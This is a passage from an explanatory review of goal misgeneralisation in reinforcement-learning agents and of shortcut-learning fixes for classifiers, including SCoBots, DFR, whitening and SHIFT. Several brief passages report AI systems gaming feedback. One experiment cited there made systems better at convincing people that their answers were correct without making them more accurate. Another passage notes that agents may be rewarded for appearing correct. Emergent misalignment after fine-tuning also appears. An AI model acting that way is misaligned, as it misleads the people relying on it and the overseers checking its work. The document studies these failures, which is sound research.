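The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in most experiments researchers have to judge from an agent's behaviour what it is pursuing.

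### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

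Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents miss it much less often at test time, and doing so in more levels helped further. The architecture stayed the same, so the gain came from the training data.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so the researchers measured how often agents reached an invisible coin. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end reached a visible coin more often than this, so the coin must have had some influence on them.

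The agent's network has two outputs. The actor chooses actions, while the critic estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to train the actor. The critic gave high values to positions near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before it. Someone inferring the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

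### What a reward leaves open

In the original CoinRun levels, an agent earned the same reward whether its goal was to reach the coin, reach the wall or keep moving right. This is another example of the selection problem. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is simpler or gives more frequent feedback.

Unlike a classifier's label, which gives the right answer for every training image, a reward doesn't specify which action is right at each step. An agent can therefore come to pursue something that was only a means to the reward. In a maze game called Keys and Chests, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.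 Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

A wrong goal can also come from a wrong reward, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification. In one experiment it cites, feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. An agent with a misspecified reward can score well on it while doing something its designers didn't want. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was correct throughout, and the agent scored badly on it once the coin had moved.

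### Colour, shape and random seed

In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the goal was a yellow line. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it picked the gem 89% of the time, so it seemed to prefer colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a different explanation. They noticed that shrinking the images for the agent made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built simpler 5 × 5 mazes that avoided this problem and cut training time from 40 GPU hours to 40 minutes, then trained more than 1,000 agents.

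The first 100 agents differed only in random seed, which set their starting weights and training mazes. Most preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several equally competent agents had no preference. But when a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line to the gem. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain this, because neither line was yellow.

The explanation lies in how computers store colours. An image reaches the agent as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a combination of red and green. Against a black background, the objects look like this in the two relevant grids:

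| Object | Red grid | Green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the goal in training) | visible | visible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible |

An agent could find the yellow line in training using either the red or the green grid. One that uses only the green grid can't see a red line, so it goes to the gem. If the choice is between a green line and the gem, it can see both, but the line is identical to the training goal in the green grid, so the agent should go to the line. An agent that uses only the red grid should make the opposite choices. The same agent can therefore seem to prefer colour in one test and shape in another.

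The random seed largely determined which grid an agent used. With black backgrounds, agents were split roughly evenly between preferring red lines and green lines. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that these agents used both grids. An agent's preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the choice of grid explains much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour.

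Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. A study of a handful of agents would probably miss such a case.

### Concept bottleneck agents

If an agent's decisions were readable, a person might notice the wrong goal before the game changed. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, designed successive concept bottleneck agents, or SCoBots, for this purpose. They choose each action in three steps:

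1. An object extractor turns the latest frames of the game into a list of objects Ω, with properties such as position, size and colour.
2. Fixed functions calculate relations Γ between the objects, such as distance and speed.
3. A decision tree chooses an action *a* by comparing these values with thresholds. The researchers first train a small neural network to do this and then convert it into the tree.

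$$\text{frames} \rightarrow \Omega \rightarrow \Gamma \rightarrow a$$

In a skiing game, for instance, the decision tree selected the action "right" because the horizontal distance to the left flag was more than 15 pixels. Fixed formulas compute these relations, so a distance can't encode something else, as a learned concept score can. But even an accurate distance can be a spurious feature.

Across nine Atari games, SCoBots generally did about as well as ordinary deep networks trained for the same time. But in these tests SCoBots had the advantage of getting object descriptions from an existing tool, OCAtari, while the deep networks had to work from pixels.

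#### The shortcut in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. When Delfosse and colleagues read a SCoBot's decision tree, they found that the agent relied on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's. The game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball, and the heights of that paddle and the ball had a correlation of 0.996, so the agent could play well by following the opponent. It may have favoured this cue because the ball sometimes flickers on the screen.

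Heatmaps had not revealed the problem in ordinary deep agents because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that plays properly.

The researchers then hid the opponent, which kept playing as before. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, deep agents and unedited SCoBots both fell to about the level of random play. Finally, the researchers trained SCoBots without the opponent in their list of objects.

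| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | |
| Human | 14.6 | |
| Deep network | 16.4 | about random |
| SCoBot, unedited | 17.2 | about random |
| SCoBot, opponent removed | 17.5 | still able to play |

The unedited SCoBots were as fragile as the deep networks, so the readable design helped only once researchers used it to repair the agent. The repaired agent's success was also partly guaranteed, because hiding an object that isn't in its input can't change its actions. Still, readability deserves credit, because nobody had known about the shortcut until the researchers read the tree.

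This test doesn't strictly meet Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation, because an agent that falls to the level of random play has lost its competence. A version in which the opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent fits the definition better, because an agent that keeps level with the motionless opponent is competently doing the wrong thing.

#### Repairs that change the reward

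Readable concepts also make it easy to write extra rewards. The game Kangaroo has a misspecified reward, which is a different problem from a misgeneralised goal. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the young kangaroo, and the SCoBots then completed the level.

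Such repairs can go wrong. When the researchers rewarded a skiing agent for approaching the flags, it learned to stop between them, so they had to add a second reward, for speed. Removing concepts can also lower scores. In Boxing, unedited SCoBots scored 97.1 on average, while those with a shortened list of concepts scored 69.0.

### Object-centric agents on altered games

An agent can also focus on objects without being given a readable list of their properties. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) kept the game as an image but masked out everything except the objects. They trained ordinary convolutional networks with this method (OCCAM, unrelated to OccamNets) on four kinds of masked image, and compared them with one network given the full image and another given a list of object properties. Every agent scored 21 in ordinary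 Pong.

| What the agent receives | Opponent stands still | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels | −4.4 | not reported |
| Objects with their original appearance | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| Objects as plain white boxes | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Boxes coloured by type of object | 8.3 | 21.0 |
| A separate image for each type of object | 12.4 | 21.0 |
| List of object properties | −21.0 | −20.9 |

The masks directly improved performance, because nobody had told these agents to ignore the opponent. The list of properties, the most readable input, gave the worst results. Some of the masked agents' scores were uncertain, with an interval of −2 to 20 for the plain white boxes.

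Blüml and colleagues suggest that convolution favours things that are close together, as the ball and paddle are when they touch. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agent given all the pixels also used convolution.

Masking can also hide a core feature. In River Raid, the player flies a plane along a river. In the ordinary game, agents whose masks removed the river did as well as the pixel-based agent. But in a version with a straight river, the pixel-based agent scored about 6,700, while the masked agents scored only 2,700 to 2,900. The masked agents couldn't see the banks and may have learned the river's usual course instead.

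In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) make a broader comparison. They created more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games, most of them no harder than the originals. In Freeway, for example, a chicken must cross a busy road, and one variation stops all the cars. If an agent does worse on an easier variation, added difficulty can't be the reason.

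Across 15 of the games, about 130 people each practised one game and then played a variation of it. Their scores rose in 13 games and fell in two. By contrast, IMPALA, the most robust of the ordinary deep agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15.

SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, 20%. Like the other object-centric agents, they coped well with colour changes, but many gameplay changes still hurt their performance. Their advantage is a direct gain only if nobody had removed spurious concepts from them beforehand. A small drop also doesn't mean a high score, since IMPALA dropped more but still averaged above expert human performance on the altered games.

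### A decision tree with a fixed goal

A more recent paper, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), describes SYMPOL, which trains a decision tree directly because converting a trained network into one often loses a lot of information. In a task designed to cause goal misgeneralisation, the agent had to cross a small grid while avoiding lava. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved.

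Because the finished tree was readable, the researchers could predict, without first designing a test, that the agent would fail if the goal and lava moved. Using a tree did not prevent the failure, and the agent got stuck in tests with the goal and lava in new places. Getting stuck is also a loss of competence, so the agent may have memorised a route instead of learning to seek the corner.

### Does varied training make agents readable?

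The training that makes an agent robust might also make it easier to interpret. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton and colleagues propose a diversity hypothesis, which holds that agents become more interpretable as their training environments become more varied. They found interpretable internal features in an agent trained on CoinRun's automatically generated levels. To check their interpretation, they edited the agent so that it should no longer notice particular hazards, then recorded which hazards made it fail. They also found a relationship between how interpretable agents were and how well they generalised.

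If the hypothesis is right, an agent's features can become more readable as the agent becomes more robust, without either change causing the other. But the kind of variety matters, as Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment shows. Their agent trained on 100,000 different levels and learned to deal with obstacles wherever they appeared. It didn't learn to seek the coin, because the coin's position never varied. Such an agent could have perfectly readable features for enemies and obstacles and still pursue the wrong goal.

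### Choosing levels by regret

Moving the coin in some levels works if the designer already suspects its position is a problem. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study a way to find the important levels automatically. Suppose a mouse can earn a reward of up to 1 for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore never correct this behavior.

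Regret measures how much worse an agent π does on a level θ than the best possible agent would, where *V* is the expected reward:

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

In a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse's regret can be close to 1. Minimax regret training looks for the agent whose largest regret is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta}\ G(\pi; \theta)$$

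Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent within ε of this optimum is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of the available levels. Ordinary training has no such guarantee when the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is ε or less. Choosing levels by regret also works better than choosing those with the lowest reward, because an impossible maze always gives a low reward but has zero regret.

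The idea resembles group DRO but doesn't require group labels. PLR keeps a collection of levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL also makes small changes to those levels.

The researchers compared these programs with ordinary training in three maze games. In one, the task was to find cheese that was usually in the corner. Ordinary training succeeded only when the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the mazes, but all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. ACCEL with exact regret values was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of exceptions tested, down to 0.001%.

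The best possible reward on a level is rarely known exactly, so the programs normally estimate it from the highest reward the agent has ever earned there. This failed in Keys and Chests, where the agent seldom did well by chance on levels with few chests. The regret on those levels was therefore underestimated, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the agent can train on levels where the goals differ, and that the reward is correct there. If the original levels include none, a program must be able to create them, as one version of ACCEL could. The improvement comes from the choice of training data, and the agent itself is still not interpretable. By contrast, the repair in Pong needed no altered games for training, but someone had to recognise that the opponent's position was a spurious feature.

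### Language-model agents

Goal misgeneralisation isn't limited to games. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training that is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new conditions. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an early case with Gopher, a DeepMind language model that had to evaluate arithmetic expressions and ask for any values it didn't know. When there were no unknown values, it still asked a question, apparently because it had learned always to ask at least one.

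According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), training on feedback may reward language-model agents for appearing correct instead of completing the task. Over a long series of actions, even a small difference between the learned and intended goals can affect many decisions before anyone notices. One possible safeguard is a process reward model, which scores each step of an agent's reasoning. The evidence for these models comes mostly from mathematics, where someone can check each step on its own. This evidence doesn't show that they can detect an agent whose steps all look sensible but lead to the wrong goal.

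SCoBots would be hard to adapt to agents that edit software or search the web. Pong has three moving objects and a few useful relations, so a person can read the whole list and delete an item. These agents have no comparably short list. Their written reasoning is readable, but it doesn't limit what information can affect their actions.

A brief search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test of a readable architecture on a goal-misgeneralisation task for language-model agents. Ideally, such a test would involve training many copies of the model with different random seeds, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did, but they consider this infeasible for the largest models. They warn that an explanation of one model's behaviour might therefore not hold for another trained in exactly the same way.

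## How much of the gain comes from the architecture

An interpretable model can beat an ordinary one under distribution shift for reasons unrelated to its architecture. Fine-tuning DINOv2 without masks beat earlier debiasing methods on Waterbirds, and a modern training recipe more than doubled the share of accuracy that a ResNet-50 kept when local shape was removed. Changing only the last layer, the training objective or the tuning data can also bring large gains, often without making the model easier to interpret.

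### Features that ordinary networks already have

A network's last layer multiplies each feature by a weight for each class and adds up the results. A network that relies on backgrounds may have learned nothing useful about birds, or it may have learned about them but given the background too much weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR):

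1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the original training set, shortcut included.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set of examples in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common.

The balanced examples came from the validation data. The table compares worst-group accuracy with that of group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set. MultiNLI is a natural language inference dataset in which models can use words such as "never" as a shortcut to predict the label "contradiction".

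| Dataset | Ordinary training | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

On Waterbirds, the last layer's weights cause most of the failure. Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed this by testing networks on images of birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on the 100% version of Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on the usual test images but 94% on the grey ones. A network trained only on images with grey backgrounds scored 95.5%.

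These networks started from ImageNet weights, which probably included features useful for recognising birds. To test networks without pretraining, the researchers joined pairs of pictures, as Shah and colleagues had, with a digit as the shortcut. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could use the other half of the image almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. When the digit always matched and the other half was a CIFAR-10 photograph, it could not. Retraining the last layer also only partly reduces a network's preference for texture. Retraining a ResNet-50's last layer on stylised images raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on them gave 81.4%.

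#### Balanced data explains most of the gain

Retraining the last layer had seemed to help even when the new data were as unbalanced as the training set, which suggested that the procedure itself favoured core features. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the retraining. Retraining helped significantly only when its data were better balanced than the original training data, and it lowered worst-group accuracy when the balance was worse.

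Some of the earlier gains come from the data used for retraining. The standard Waterbirds validation set is better balanced than the training set, so a method that retrains on it gets examples in which the shortcut fails, even if it never uses a group label.

DFR therefore relies on extra information about which feature is core, but it also shows that only a small part of a network has to change. If a new architecture raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 15 points, it may have learned better features, or it may only have reweighted features that the ordinary network also had.

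### Rescaling the features

The last layer can also improve without balanced data. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, start from the preference for small weights that Puli and colleagues linked to shortcuts. Suppose the features have variance $\lambda_k$ along direction *k*, and $v_k$ is how strongly the output varies along it. The size of the weights *w* is then

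$$\lVert w \rVert^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

A direction with 100 times the variance needs a hundredth of the squared weight norm to produce the same margin, so a prominent background has an advantage over a subtle beak. Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling the features so that every direction has a variance of 1. It also pushes the classifier towards uniform margins, because the max-margin solution on whitened data has the smallest average squared margin among solutions that give every example a margin of at least 1.

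Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, whitened its final features and fitted a new last layer. Worst-group accuracy was 13.5 points higher than without whitening. Accuracy also improved on CelebA, but the difference on MultiNLI was not statistically significant, perhaps because negation words are not a high-variance feature. Whitening needs no group labels and adds no interpretable part to the network. It makes the model less likely to rely on high-variance features, whether core or spurious, so it is another bias that helps only when it suits the task.

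### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each label given the input. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, instead trained models to estimate the probability of the whole input *x* given the label *y*, and chose the label with the highest value of

$$p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

The text classifier was a transformer trained to predict the words of a passage following a token for its class. It labeled a new passage with the class whose token made the passage most probable. The image classifier used a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from a picture. For each possible label, the model predicted the noise added to the image, and the classifier chose the label with the smallest average error.

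The table gives accuracy on data like the training data, then accuracy on the worst group or in new conditions. Camelyon contains microscope images of tissue, and its test images come from a hospital that isn't in the training data. FMoW contains satellite images from different regions and years. The last comparison column gives the best result among three methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts.

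| Dataset | Ordinary, familiar data | Generative, familiar data | Ordinary, shifted | Best of three other methods, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

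Li and colleagues trained all the classifiers from scratch and chose their settings without group labels. Training from scratch explains why ordinary networks scored low on Waterbirds. The generative classifiers did best under all five shifts, though only narrowly on CelebA. On CivilComments, they gained under the shift but lost almost 11 points on familiar data.

#### Why they rely less on shortcuts

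The researchers argue that an ordinary classifier loses its training signal once a shortcut fits the typical examples. They think a generative model keeps learning from all examples because it can always improve its description of them. Measurements on CivilComments support this explanation, as the training signal from typical examples quickly vanished in the ordinary classifier but rose slightly in the generative one.

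They also tested some rival explanations:

- **Learning to model text in general.** On CivilComments, they trained a transformer to predict the words first and the label last. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for the same transformer trained only to predict the label and 61.4% for the generative classifier. The order therefore matters, although part of this gap reflects a weak baseline, since an ordinary classifier with a more suitable transformer scored 53.3%.
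- **Model size.** The diffusion model had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for a ResNet-50. Using a larger ResNet did not help on Waterbirds. Even the largest was much smaller than the diffusion model, but on CivilComments the generative classifier was the smaller of the two.
- **A pretrained encoder.** The diffusion models worked on compressed images from an encoder trained on other data. Replacing it with a simple compression method fitted to each dataset improved accuracy on Camelyon but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 79.4% to 61.7%. The encoder may therefore account for more than a third of the 47-point gain there.

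A simpler experiment shows when the generative approach should fail. The researchers compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points. When the core feature varied little within each class, the generative method learned to ignore the spurious feature from as few as 16 examples. When the core feature had four times as much spread, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data. The generative method favours features that are consistent within a class, and core features aren't always consistent.

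This method is closely related to whitening. If Σ describes how the features vary together and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the class averages, its weights are

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

Holstege and colleagues derived almost the same formula for a max-margin classifier on whitened data, when the classes are balanced and there are more features than examples. The main difference is that their Σ measures variation across all the data rather than within each class. So two methods that look very different can share much of their inductive bias.

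Generative classifiers offer some insight into what they have learned, because they can produce examples of each class. On CelebA, an image generated for the label "blond" came to show a man as training progressed, which suggests that the model was linking hair colour less strongly with gender. But Li and colleagues point out that two classifiers can have identical accuracy and produce very different images. The network that computes the probabilities is no easier to interpret than an ordinary one, so the improvement comes from the objective, not from interpretability. Classification also takes a lot of compute, since the image classifiers had to process 100 noisy copies of each picture for every label.

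### Repair without a readable architecture

A person can also repair an ordinary language model by adding a readable layer of analysis after training. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, demonstrated this on short biographies. They trained a classifier on the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the profession perfectly. Their method, SHIFT, works as follows:

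1. Sparse autoencoders divide the model's internal activity into features.
2. For each feature *a*, the method estimates how much the classifier's loss *m* would change if the feature were zero: $m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x)$. It keeps the features with large effects.
3. A person looks at the text that activates each of these features and decides whether it is relevant to the task.
4. The method sets the irrelevant features to zero. Further training on the original biographies is optional.

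The researchers examined 67 features and rejected 55, including some that promoted female-associated words. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the gender column, 50% means the predictions no longer reveal gender.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
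| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 sparse features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Readability mattered here. Marks and colleagues couldn't interpret the model's original neurons well enough to choose among them, and even choosing neurons with the help of gender labels worked much less well. But the readable features came from autoencoders, not from the language model's architecture.

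Unlike DFR, SHIFT needed no labelled examples in which the shortcut failed, because a person judged which feature was core. Further training on the biased data also helped SHIFT, whereas ordinary retraining made Enouen and Galhotra's concept bottlenecks rely on new background concepts. Presumably the 55 removed features carried most of the information about gender, so little of the shortcut was left to relearn. However, the researchers had set up the shortcut themselves, and the autoencoders left 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's activity unexplained.

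*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) handled the task from this experiment with fewer features and less computing time. *Aligned Training* (2026) used a benchmark adapted from SHIFT and found that changing how the autoencoder is trained can make spurious features easier to remove without damaging others.

#### Blocking features during fine-tuning

Researchers can also intervene while a model is learning. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can produce harmful behaviour in unrelated situations, a problem called emergent misalignment. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) identified a small set of internal features that controlled this behaviour and discouraged the model from strengthening them during fine-tuning. Across six kinds of training data, this reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without making the model worse at the intended task.

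The problem returned after enough fine-tuning, apparently because the model began to use other features or layers. Blocking some features or layers still leaves training pressure to use others, so a repair that works immediately after training may fail after further training.

#### Repair that nobody reads

In *ShortcutProbe* (2025), Zheng, Ye and Zhang automate the search for shortcuts in an ordinary network. They compare examples from different classes that the network gives the same label, such as waterbirds on water and landbirds that it misclassifies as waterbirds. Something other than the bird probably leads to that label in both cases. They use a small program to find the directions in the network's features that these examples share, then retrain the last layer so that those directions no longer predict the label. This improved robustness without anyone naming the shortcut. But the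 method needs examples that the network misclassifies because of the shortcut, and features shared by two classes could occasionally be task-relevant.

### Hidden supervision

Some readable models get information about the core feature that their ordinary baselines don't, such as bird attributes or iFAM's assumption about the edges of photographs. The size of a mask can also carry such information. In Alshami and colleagues' experiments, a target area of 35% gave the best result on the 100% version of Waterbirds, but 25% was better on TravelingBirds. Choosing between these targets by testing on mismatched backgrounds uses knowledge of the shortcut. So does choosing when to stop training in the same way, and the stopping point can matter a great deal, as it did in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

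Even methods presented as not needing group labels often use them to select the final model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) states that every method in its comparison did so, including those designed to avoid group labels. Zheng and colleagues note that methods that guess the groups in the training data still need labelled validation groups to specify which biases to address.

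*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares methods tuned with and without group labels. Without the labels, the researchers chose settings by accuracy on the worst class instead of the worst group. The table gives worst-group accuracy. JTT trains a network twice, giving extra weight in the second round to the examples it got wrong in the first. CVaR DRO concentrates on the examples with the highest loss. MARLA, the researchers' own method, corrects the last layer only along directions where mistakes are concentrated.

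| Method | Waterbirds, no labels | Waterbirds, labels | CelebA, no labels | CelebA, labels | CivilComments, no labels | CivilComments, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 69.1% | 57.6% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| New last layer, balanced classes | 76.3% | 76.3% | 69.6% | 70.4% | 67.8% | 68.5% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.5% | 75.5% | 60.2% | 62.2% | 62.9% | 68.7% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 86.7% | 48.3% | 81.1% | 51.0% | 69.3% |
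| MARLA | 90.1% | 90.7% | 82.8% | 85.0% | 71.6% | 72.9% |

JTT came second to MARLA on all three datasets when it had group labels, but without them it did worse than ordinary training on CelebA and CivilComments. Part of the difference may come from differences in implementation, because the JTT scores with labels are from earlier papers. But on hospital records of heart patients, where the researchers ran both versions themselves, JTT scored 90.2% with labels and 67.2% without.

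Beating ordinary training is not enough to show that a readable model's architecture is especially robust, because methods that change only the training can do the same. MARLA reached 90.1% on Waterbirds with an ordinary ResNet-50 and no group labels. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that another such method, Learning from Failure, raised worst-group accuracy from 64.9% to 79.1% on the 95% version and from 46.4% to 61.5% on the 100% version.

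Results reported for the same method can come from very different setups. Kirichenko and colleagues got 92.9% on Waterbirds with DFR. Gourabathina and colleagues got 89.0% without group labels, and Li and colleagues got 31.6%, also without group labels but with a network trained from scratch. Pretraining is one obvious difference, and the balance of the retraining data may be another.

#### How to check for it

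One way to check for hidden supervision is to list every choice made using knowledge of the core feature, then make those choices again without that knowledge. *ProME* (2026) does part of this by sorting the methods it compares by their access to group labels. For extra annotations, such as bird attributes, the ordinary network can be trained to predict them as a second task. If it then does as well as the bottleneck, the annotations explain the gain.

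Another check is to reverse the task, as Petryk and colleagues did with Waterbirds. A mask that favours compact objects should now do worse than an ordinary network. If the method does well on both tasks after retuning for each, the tuning probably determines which feature it uses.

### A fair test

The basic test of a direct gain compares two unedited models that differ only in the constraint. These steps would make it fair:

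1. **Build an unconstrained twin.** Keep the same layers but switch off the constraint. For AIM, this means leaving the masks open without removing the extra pathway. For a concept bottleneck, it means keeping the attribute labels but letting the class prediction use other information.
2. **Match the resources.** This includes computing power as well as data, labels and pretraining.
3. **Match the tuning.** Try the same number of settings for each model and choose them with the same validation data. Report one set of results tuned without group labels and another tuned with them.
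4. **Repeat the training.** Use several random seeds and report every group, since a gain in the worst group can come with a loss elsewhere.
5. **Test repair separately.** After testing the unedited models, give people the same time and information to repair each one, which measures whether readability makes repair more successful.
6. **Add a shortcut that the designers did not anticipate.** Someone else should choose it after the designers have fixed the architecture and its settings.

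Retraining the last layer of both models on the same balanced data would help explain any difference. If the unconstrained twin then performs as well as the constrained model, the constraint had mainly changed how the model weighted its features. If the constrained model still performs better, it has probably learned better features or kept spurious information out of them.

Designers usually know the flaws in the standard datasets, so tests should include a shortcut they did not anticipate. A model that masks backgrounds should be tested with a coloured mark on the bird, and one that uses bird attributes with a difference in image compression. Gourabathina and colleagues ran a related test on CivilComments, tuning each method on comments about one identity group and then testing it on all of them. When the known group was Black people, AFR, a form of last-layer retraining that gives more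 weight to likely mistakes, scored 38.1% on the worst group, compared with 48.0% for ordinary training. When every group was known during tuning, AFR scored 68.7%, compared with 63.2% for ordinary training.
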